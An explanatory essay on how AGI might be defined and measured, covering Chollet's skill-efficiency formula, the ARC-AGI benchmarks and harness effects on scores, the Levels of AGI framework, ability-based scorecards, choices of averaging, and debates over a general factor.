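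A practical test could use a random sample of environments and a measure of complexity that also counts running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) took up the problem of building such a test and acknowledged that it was not straightforward. Legg and Hutter had already explained why they wouldn't define intelligence by a practical test. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. Similarly, a developer can build an AI that does well in a fixed list of environments without being intelligent.

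### Skill divided by preparation

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that most AI tests measure the wrong thing. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguishes intelligence from skill, which he regards as its product. Developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a known task by building in the knowledge or by supplying enough training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Leaving out the averaging over tasks and over different courses of training, each task contributes:

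value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The value of a task is how much we care about it. Priors are the share of the solution's information that the system had before it started learning. Experience is the useful new information it received while learning, also measured as a share of the solution. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that is missing from the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that performed perfectly in training, combined. If that program also works in the test, the difficulty is zero.

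Suppose two systems learn a new puzzle game, and each then wins 90% of the levels it hasn't seen. Both have priors of 0.1, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both, and the task's value is 1. System A needed ten practice games, which gave it experience of 0.2. System B needed a thousand, which gave it 1.4. (Experience can exceed 1 because the formula charges a slow learner again for information that it has met before but failed to absorb.)

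- System A: 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 1.5
- System B: 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 1.4) = 0.3

By this measure A is five times as intelligent as B, although their test scores are the same.

A tester who ran the training might be able to get these numbers. But a commercial model arrives already trained, and its developer usually keeps the training data secret. Its outputs don't show whether it is more like A or B. Even a complete account of its internal process might not help, because a slow learner and a fast one can end up using the same method, as Sheppard and colleagues' division networks may have done. Chollet's measure requires facts about a system's history, which are different from facts about its outputs or current workings.

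This measure also matches Block's conclusion that the lookup table has no intelligence. The table holds every answer before the test begins, so its generalisation difficulty and its intelligence score are both zero. Legg and Hutter's measure would give the same table a score near the maximum.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to a rate of learning, though it accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence. Chen and colleagues argued that slow learning doesn't make someone a worse chess master. That is true, but a claim of general intelligence also covers unfamiliar games. If you had to choose one of two chess masters to learn a new game quickly, you would want to know how long each had taken to learn chess. Chollet presents the formula only as a useful definition, not as the one true definition.

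Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible machines. In his view, human intelligence is itself specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. He therefore thinks a test of human-like intelligence should use tasks that suit people.

Chollet's formula is no easier to calculate than theirs, because it measures information by the same uncomputable kind of complexity. He says fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, and he designed a test intended to keep priors and experience the same for everyone.

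### Coloured grids, 2019 to 2025

That test is now called ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 puzzles in the format that ConceptARC later borrowed, usually with about three worked examples each. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret for official scoring. The puzzles rely on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as a sense of objects, small numbers and simple shapes, rather than on language or schooling. Children have most of this knowledge by the age of four.

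ARC-AGI is still an output test, since it scores only the finished grids. A high score can indicate efficient learning if the puzzles are new to everyone, but not if a developer has found a way to practise for them.

People find the puzzles fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, while OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on a public set. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples, without learning anything. All the 2020 entries combined could solve 49%, so blind search could already solve almost half of a test meant to measure intelligence.

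Later systems got similar scores by very different methods. The first two in this table tied on the same private puzzles in 2024, while the others were tested on different puzzle sets.

| System | Method | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agnis Liukis's entry | Brute-force search through combinations of grid operations | 40% |
| Guillermo Barbadillo's entry | A small language model, trained further on each puzzle's examples, plus program search | 40% |
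| Ryan Greenblatt's solver | GPT-4o wrote thousands of programs per puzzle, and the solver chose those that fitted the examples | 43% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | A network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer | 45% |

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports the last result. The network is thousands of times smaller than an ordinary language model and is clearly not an AGI.

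Two systems can also get the same score by solving different puzzles. Researchers found that program search and direct prediction of the grid tended to solve different ones. And a system can raise its score by searching for longer. Chollet and colleagues estimated that Greenblatt's method would reach 85% if it generated and debugged about 100 million programs per puzzle. They concluded that a score now reflects a method together with the amount of computing it uses, rather than the method alone.

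Results from OpenAI's o3 soon showed how much the budget matters. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that a preview version scored 75.7% in December 2024 at about $26 a puzzle. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 a puzzle. A person would do a puzzle for about $5. By then, a combination of cheap contest entries could score 81% on the private set, between o3's two results.

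ARC Prize considered o3 a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but not an AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles and gave no further details, and ARC Prize had no version without this training for comparison. So nobody outside OpenAI could calculate the denominator of Chollet's formula.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but used rules with several interacting steps, so people took about five minutes to solve an average puzzle instead of thirty seconds. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle. The best contest entry that year scored 24%, at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle.

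Commercial models did better, partly because of the software around them (the harness). Chollet and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by itself, at $0.81 a puzzle. The company Poetiq put it in a harness that repeatedly checked and refined its solutions, and it scored 54% at $31 a puzzle. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at about half that cost. It also describes a solver that made many calls to GPT-5.2 and scored 72.9% at $39 a puzzle.

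By then the organisers no longer believed that every system was new to the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its next test, explains how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeated millions of times, this would cover most of the kinds of puzzle in the secret set without leaking any of them. This is subtler than the contamination of SWE-bench, where models had seen the actual answers. As some evidence of familiarity, the paper reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colours for those numbers, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. As Beger and colleagues found with similar puzzles, some correct grids also come from rules that the designers never intended.

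### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the grids with games. An ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a board of 64 by 64 squares. The player can press a few keys, undo moves and sometimes click on a square, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has several levels that build on one another.

The designers took care to make the games different from one another. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also required that random play beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

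The score measures how few actions a player needs to finish each level, including those used to work out the rules, but thinking doesn't count as an action. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and a model takes 20, the ratio is 0.5, which the foundation squares to give 25%. If the model takes 100 actions, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by finishing others in very few actions.

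This is closer to Chollet's definition than the grid puzzles were, because it counts the experience a player gets during the test, though still not the experience the player had beforehand.

The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games because it kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who gave up don't affect it. An average person would still score well below 100%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates the average human tester's score on the public games at 48%.

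The leading models did far worse. When the benchmark launched, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two newer models. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.

### Which Astra did they test?

OpenAI found the July score puzzling because GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Its researchers examined how the model played and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

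OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

*ARC-AGI-3* concluded that a high score from a specially built harness can reflect the intelligence of the people who built it, so ARC Prize used a bare set-up. Before the launch, ARC Prize had paid researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three of the games. One harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

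That objection applies much less to OpenAI's settings, which contain nothing about the games. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation therefore tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on games that the foundation doesn't publish:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between requests |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
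| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same weights had scored 62.7% in the standard harness, the benchmark's own software. Both scores are correct, but they belong to different systems. In the standard harness, Astra has to decide which parts of its reasoning to write down before it loses the rest. In the harness that produced the 99.9%, it keeps its earlier reasoning, and it scored 96.7% even at the lowest effort setting. The standard harness was therefore mostly testing how well Astra takes notes. Brockman had called the way a system keeps its memory a "detail", but changing it here raised the score by 37 points.

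ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games even in the standard harness. It also uses that harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms, which is sensible. But the other harness seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The players had no notepad or code interpreter, but Astra had no code interpreter in either harness. OpenAI deploys its models with the memory settings, so the system with those settings is the relevant one for anyone using the model.

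In the run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected even a successful AI to need much more exploration than a person, but it found that leading models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people once they understand it. An agent described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) fits this pattern. It cleared 143 of 183 levels in the public games, and on the typical cleared level it used 77% as many actions as the human baseline.

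The low early scores are therefore poor evidence that models couldn't learn new games. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five of the public games into text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose official score was 0.40%, cleared every level, averaging 29 steps per level against 47 for people. The comparison isn't exact, because the public games are easier than the hidden ones and the conversion changed some of the spatial puzzles. But the result suggests that much of the difficulty came from reading the board, and that the official score badly understates how fast the model learns.

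### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize says that Astra's result is a major milestone but not proof of AGI, a limit it had warned about before any model came close. Unlike most real work, its games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and a level ends when the player reaches that goal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also objects that the whole series may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

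In 2019, Chollet listed as a weakness of the first test that nobody had shown that success on it predicts success at anything else. He also compared his hopes for it with the old hope that progress in chess would lead to broad intelligence. GPT-5.6 Sol makes it harder to treat the test as a predictor, because it solved an open problem in mathematics but played simple games badly until someone changed its settings.

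The scores also don't show how much Astra had practised. The hidden games are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes narrow preparation harder. But a developer could generate huge numbers of other games and train a model on them, and a new game might then be fairly similar to some the model had already played. Some preparation is surely fair, since a person who has played video games for years has an advantage too. But Chollet's formula divides by the amount of preparation, and nobody can say how much Astra had.

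Learning one new game quickly is also different from getting better at learning new games. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested whether a model benefits from keeping a record of its earlier work. Kimi K3.1 Pro spent 37% less on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it had seen before than a copy whose memory the researchers had reset, and 13% less on familiar ARC-AGI-3 games. It saved nothing on new puzzles or games. The researchers tried only fairly simple kinds of memory on these tests, so a better design might change the result. Still, a person who had played fifty of these games would probably expect the next one to be easier.

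When o3 came out, ARC Prize proposed a different sign of AGI: people would no longer be able to invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. This resembles Walsh's bet about the eight-year-old. It avoids relying on any single test, and it explains why the foundation keeps producing new versions of its benchmark. But it can't confirm an AGI by a fixed date, because designers who run out of ideas this year may think of something next year. The result also depends partly on how inventive the designers are.

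### A model that knows nothing after 1911

Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has suggested directly controlling what a system learns before the test. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he proposes training a model only on what people knew in 1911, then testing whether it can derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

Much of the material was available by then. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's law predicts. In 1911 Einstein also argued that the sun's gravity bends starlight, though his figure was half the correct one. The model would have to find the theory that brings all this together. This task is a far harder version of the test in which Vafa and colleagues checked whether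 a model that predicts orbits had learned the law of force.

The proposal deals with the weakness in Chollet's measure better than a secret set of puzzles does. The tester would have the entire training set and so wouldn't need to trust a developer's account of it. A model that solves an open problem can't have copied the answer either, but its training data may contain unpublished hints or nearly finished attempts that outsiders don't know about. With the 1911 model, anyone could search the data to see how much of the work others had already done.

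This test would be difficult to carry out. Scanned copies of old books often have modern introductions and notes, and a single paragraph about curved spacetime could spoil the experiment. The testers also know the answer, so they could unintentionally steer the model towards it through their questions or by keeping whichever of many versions came closest. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a model might fail because it had too little to learn from. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, so a pass would be much more informative than a failure.

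## What do definitions built for measurement count as AGI?

Definitions built for measurement generally count a system as an AGI if it matches people across a wide range of mental abilities. They differ in which abilities they include, which people they compare the system with, and whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Because of such differences, OpenAI's GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI on one scale and 24% on another that uses almost the same marks.

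### Defining something by how you measure it

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept is "nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, length means whatever you get by laying a ruler end to end. Astronomers can't lay rulers between the stars, so they calculate those distances from angles and light. Bridgman concluded that, strictly speaking, they are measuring a different concept, even though we call both length.

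The psychologist Edwin Boring took a similar view of IQ in 1923, in an article called *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*. He meant his line "Intelligence is what the tests test" as a starting definition, to be used until psychologists knew enough to extend it. He also wished psychologists had chosen a more technical word, because people ordinarily mean much more by "intelligence".

An operational definition of AGI lets people who disagree about most other things agree on a test result. But people tend to keep using "AGI" in its broader sense, so they start treating the test as equivalent to the broader property without deciding to. If a developer trained a model only on the test and it passed, anyone who accepted the definition would have to call it an AGI.

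In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl considered properties that no single test defines. They argued that to show a test measures such a property, researchers need a theory that connects the property to other things they can observe. For example, if a test measures anxiety, people waiting for surgery should score higher than people on holiday, scores should fall after an effective treatment, and the test should agree better with other measures of anxiety than with a vocabulary quiz. If one of these predictions fails, the test or the theory is flawed.

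Cronbach and Meehl also recommended studying how people arrive at their answers. If pupils fail a maths test because they misread the questions, their low scores don't show that they are bad at maths. So evidence about process has been part of construct validity from the beginning, but the best-known definitions of AGI are meant to work without it.

### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to organize the different uses of the term "AGI". They rated systems by performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and by generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks they can do at that standard.

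| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculators, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
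| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the best chatbots "competent" at writing short essays and simple programs, but only "emerging" at most tasks, including mathematics.

The grid is a good way to compare claims by people who mean different things by "AGI". Agüera y Arcas says that AGI arrived with the language models of 2023, and he means what Morris and colleagues call Emerging AGI. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues match with Exceptional AGI. They think Competent AGI is closest to what most people have meant by the term.

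Their first principle is to define AGI by "capabilities, not processes". They argue that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects on the world. They also say that nobody agrees on how to test for consciousness, so requiring it would make a definition impractical. And transformers do well without learning as people do, which suggests to them that a human-like process isn't necessary. In a footnote, though, they allow that advances in reading models' internals may one day make it possible to measure processes, and that such measures could be relevant to future definitions.

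The percentiles are less precise than they look because the comparison group varies. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its written English against people who are fluent and literate in English. Yet they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, which compares it with everybody. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses Competent AGI as its working definition of AGI but describes it as the level of the median human. For programming, this lowers the standard from the median programmer, who can do it for a living, to the median human, who can't program at all.

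Comparing systems with skilled adults also sets a standard that no individual person meets. A lawyer who speaks two languages is still a beginner at radiology, accounting and thousands of other languages. If the list of tasks includes many specialisms, even a Competent AGI must have a wider range of skills than any person has ever had.

Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks to include, how many a system must pass, or whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They expect the required share to be very high but not 100%, because people aren't good at everything either. They want testers to keep adding tasks to the benchmark until the only remaining failures are too odd to matter in practice. So *Levels of AGI* is a plan for an operational definition rather than a finished one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also points out that the plan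 has no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote it.

The generality scale has only two values, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces these with five grades, based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. This seems a clear improvement, because a system that can do half of all office tasks is neither narrow nor fully general.

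### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does specify what to test. It counts an AI as an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It identifies those abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of data on how people's test scores correlate. The theory underlies most modern IQ tests.

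Each of ten abilities is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models:

| Ability | One of the tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
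| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film shown last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
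| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI has released several much stronger models since GPT-5. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two models.

The published tasks are examples, and solving them all doesn't automatically earn full marks. Hendrycks and colleagues want evaluators to use the best tests available at the time and judge whether a system has the ability. This makes it harder for a developer to train for the test. But they accept that evaluators could then score the same model differently, which reduces the agreement an operational definition is supposed to provide.

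It's also unclear whether tests designed for people measure the same abilities in a machine. Repeating a list of numbers backwards is a good test of human working memory because people have to hold the list in their heads, but a language model can look back at the list the whole time. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers would have to check psychological tests for construct validity before using them on computers.

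In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework that also divides intelligence into ten parts, though not the same ten. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. Morris and Legg worked on both this framework and *Levels of AGI*.

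Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts for lacking good comparisons with people. They propose giving the same private tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each of ten faculties, testers would then calculate the percentage of these adults that a system outperforms, producing a profile of ten percentages with no overall score. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition didn't exist when it was written.

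According to the paper, a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together. If people's scores are normally distributed and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven is above the median on all ten, and only about one in eleven is below it on all ten. A system exactly at the median on every faculty would outperform the people in that last group on all ten, but everyone else would beat it on at least one. About ten people in eleven would also have at least one of what the paper calls "significant cognitive weaknesses".

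That isn't necessarily a fault in the test, but it means "human-level" can describe either a system as good as a typical person overall or one with none of a typical person's weak spots, which is much harder to achieve.

### How the internal process comes back in

All three groups want to measure what a system does and ignore how it does it, but none of them fully succeeds. Judged on capability alone, a pocket calculator belongs with Stockfish among the narrow superhuman systems, but Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0 because it isn't AI. They also put Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, at Level 0 because people do the work, though its outputs could easily equal those of skilled adults. These decisions are sensible, but nobody could make them from the outputs alone. Shieber's program for relaying messages between two judges illustrates the same point.

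Burnell and colleagues likewise remain "agnostic" about a system's mechanisms, but they define reasoning as drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles. They add that automatic pattern matching wouldn't normally count. Two systems could therefore give the same answers to the same logic puzzles even if only one was reasoning. Memory tests raise a similar difficulty. If a system looks up a historical date on the Internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues propose keeping the tasks secret, varying their format, and giving people the same tools as the machine. This is the method of choosing questions on which different processes would give different answers. It can work only if the tester cares which process produced the answer.

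Hendrycks and colleagues call some workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a model with no long-term memory may reread a long record of everything it has done, and a model that recalls facts incorrectly may search a database. They say these methods create a "brittle illusion of general capability". But their sample tasks for long-term memory include formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. An agent with no long-term memory could do this by keeping good notes, and an evaluator who scored only the balance sheet would have to give it credit. If the workaround is brittle, the agent should start to fail when the week is longer or busier.

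Others conclude that a definition should explicitly describe the process. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, argue that a low score may reflect a lack of ability or unfamiliar material, and that a high score may reflect training on the test. Chollet's definition, which divides skill by preparation, addresses the same problem. Subasioglu and Subasioglu also object to the way Chen and colleagues accumulate evidence across tiers of tests, arguing that adding more tests won't help if nobody has shown that the individual tests measure general intelligence.

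This is right only if the tests share a flaw, such as leaked answers. Some of their evidence is also outdated. They cite scores in the low single digits on ARC-AGI-2, but systems later scored over 70% on that test.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu define "true intelligence" by five features of a system's design, including senses that work together in a body, built-in drives, and a network of concepts that the system can reorganise. They admit the definition is a stipulation, and they leave open whether a system with all five features would be truly intelligent. Their main complaint about performance-based definitions is that these don't specify what researchers should build. But a definition can state what counts as reaching AGI without specifying how to build it.

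### Nine strong abilities and one missing

Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 81%. Its geometric mean, which you get by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, is 0% because one of the scores is zero. Choosing between the two averages therefore means deciding whether strength in some abilities can compensate for the lack of another.

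Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean of ten scores but warn that it can mislead. A system with full marks on nine and zero on long-term memory storage would score 90%, yet it would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total. They weight the scores equally but concede that other weights would also be reasonable.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general intelligence needs at least adequate ability in every area, as an engine needs all its essential parts. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable number, *p*:

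M(*p*) = (average of the scores, each raised to the power *p*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. For the system with nine scores of 90% and one of 0%, the results are:

- *p* = 1 (arithmetic mean): 81%
- *p* = 0.5: 73%
- *p* = 0 (geometric mean): 0%
- *p* = −1 (harmonic mean): 0%

As *p* decreases without limit, the result approaches the system's lowest score. Fourati avoids choosing a single *p* by averaging the results over every *p* from −1 to 1. For the system above, this average is about 32%.

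On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, while their arithmetic means are 27% and 58%. (Fourati's 58% is one point higher than the published total.) GPT-5's two scores differ largely because it gets zero for long-term memory storage.

Zeros also cause a technical problem, because formulas with a negative *p* divide by the scores. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with a very small floor value, and the choice of floor affects the result. With a floor of one millionth of full marks, the geometric mean in the example is about 23%, and with one billionth it is about 11%. Without a floor, GPT-5's published geometric mean of 16% would be zero.

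Fourati supports the 24% figure by noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on a separate test, ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model. This is weak evidence, since the percentage on any test depends on how hard its designers made it. Within months, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% on the same puzzles.

Fourati's basic objection to the arithmetic mean is sound, but his measure penalizes a single weak ability rather too heavily. It rates our system with nine excellent abilities and no memory as equal to one that scores 32% on everything. Most employers would probably prefer the system without memory, since written notes could partly make up for what it lacks. Raising its memory score from 0% to 10% would lift its geometric mean from 0% to 72%, but its arithmetic mean by only one point. Whether that small gain deserves so much credit depends on what the ability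 is for, which no formula can determine.

Another approach is to set a minimum for every ability. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and scores an agent in each family by its worst result. To reach a given level, the agent must pass a threshold in every family, so strong results can't make up for weak ones. But adding a test can only lower the worst result or leave it unchanged, so an agent tested on fifty sets of memory tasks will usually score lower than an equally good agent tested on five.

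### Is there one general ability behind the scores?

If one underlying ability produced all of a model's scores, the choice of average would matter much less. Psychologists have debated whether people have such an ability ever since Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which he attributed to a general factor, *g*. A single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in people's scores.

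In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a similar factor in language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. For 19 models with scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, this combination accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

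That is a much stronger general factor than people have, but it isn't good evidence of a single general ability. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size, vocabulary and running speed rise together because all three increase with age. Similarly, newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Krakauer points out that models also share much of their training data, and that developers work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks.

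He distinguishes a statistical *g*, which summarises the correlations, from a psychological *g*, a real capacity that causes them. The first can exist without the second. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson suggested that each test might draw on a large sample of small, separate skills. Any two tests would then share some skills, so their scores would correlate even if nobody had a general ability.

When Krakauer divided the models by release date, the factor was weaker among the newer ones. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the differences among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. The later group included models trained to reason at length before answering. He suggests that models were becoming more specialised, with some better at long chains of reasoning and others at recalling a wide range of facts. Four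 models are far too few to establish this, as he acknowledges. The newer models also scored close to full marks on some benchmarks, so the differences between their scores there were small and may be mostly chance.

A general factor also can't show that a particular system is general, because it describes only how systems differ from one another. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every model in a study had that same gap, it would add nothing to the differences between them, and the general factor could still account for nearly all of those differences.

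### Would enough specialists count as general?

A system may not need one general ability to count as AGI, though David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less", as physicists do when they use the same inverse square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. On their view, a vast collection of specialised calculators wouldn't be intelligent, however many problems it solved.

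Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that people mostly do "more with more". In one experiment, psychologists asked people how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. Only 3 of 15 people found the answer when the story appeared to be part of a memory test. In another version, the experimenters told people to use the story, and 76% found at least part of the answer.

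Experts have narrow skills too. Kilov cites studies in which radiologists were no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in *Where's Waldo?* pictures, and neurologists were poor at diagnosing heart conditions. When experimenters changed the rules of bridge, the best players had the most trouble adapting. Kilov says experts may look flexible because they have met so many variations that situations which seem new to an onlooker are familiar to them. He concludes that if we call these people intelligent, we should accept that an "archipelago of experts", a machine made of millions of separate specialist modules, could be a general intelligence.

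This challenges the usual contrast between general intelligence and a large stock of narrow skills. If Kilov is right, a sceptic who found only specialised routines inside a model would not have shown that it lacked general intelligence. The sceptic would still have to find out how much the routines covered.

The evidence that experts' skills transfer poorly to other fields is persuasive, but it is much weaker evidence of how well people can learn those fields. A radiologist who is ordinary at picture puzzles can still learn to drive, raise a child and retrain as a teacher. A fixed collection of specialists can't do any of this unless someone adds the right specialist. An archipelago that could produce new specialists when it needed them would have a much stronger claim to be an AGI, though the process that produced them might be the general ability that Kilov says an archipelago can do without.

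Testers could also look for gaps between specialisms by setting tasks that need several at once. For example, a doctor may have to explain a drug interaction to a frightened patient who speaks little English, which requires pharmacology, tact and simple language. A system built from separate modules might pass a test of each skill and still handle this conversation badly.

### Astra's results on the proposed tests

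Because there are so many definitions of AGI, a new model will usually satisfy some and not others. The AGI Society collected GPT-6 Astra's results to compare them with the tests that researchers have proposed. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and up to 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, between 57% and 60% on three other difficult benchmarks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

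Other tests had no direct results. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society had only evidence from earlier GPT models. The list also includes the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The AGI Society cautioned that several proposed dimensions of general intelligence had not been directly evaluated on Astra.

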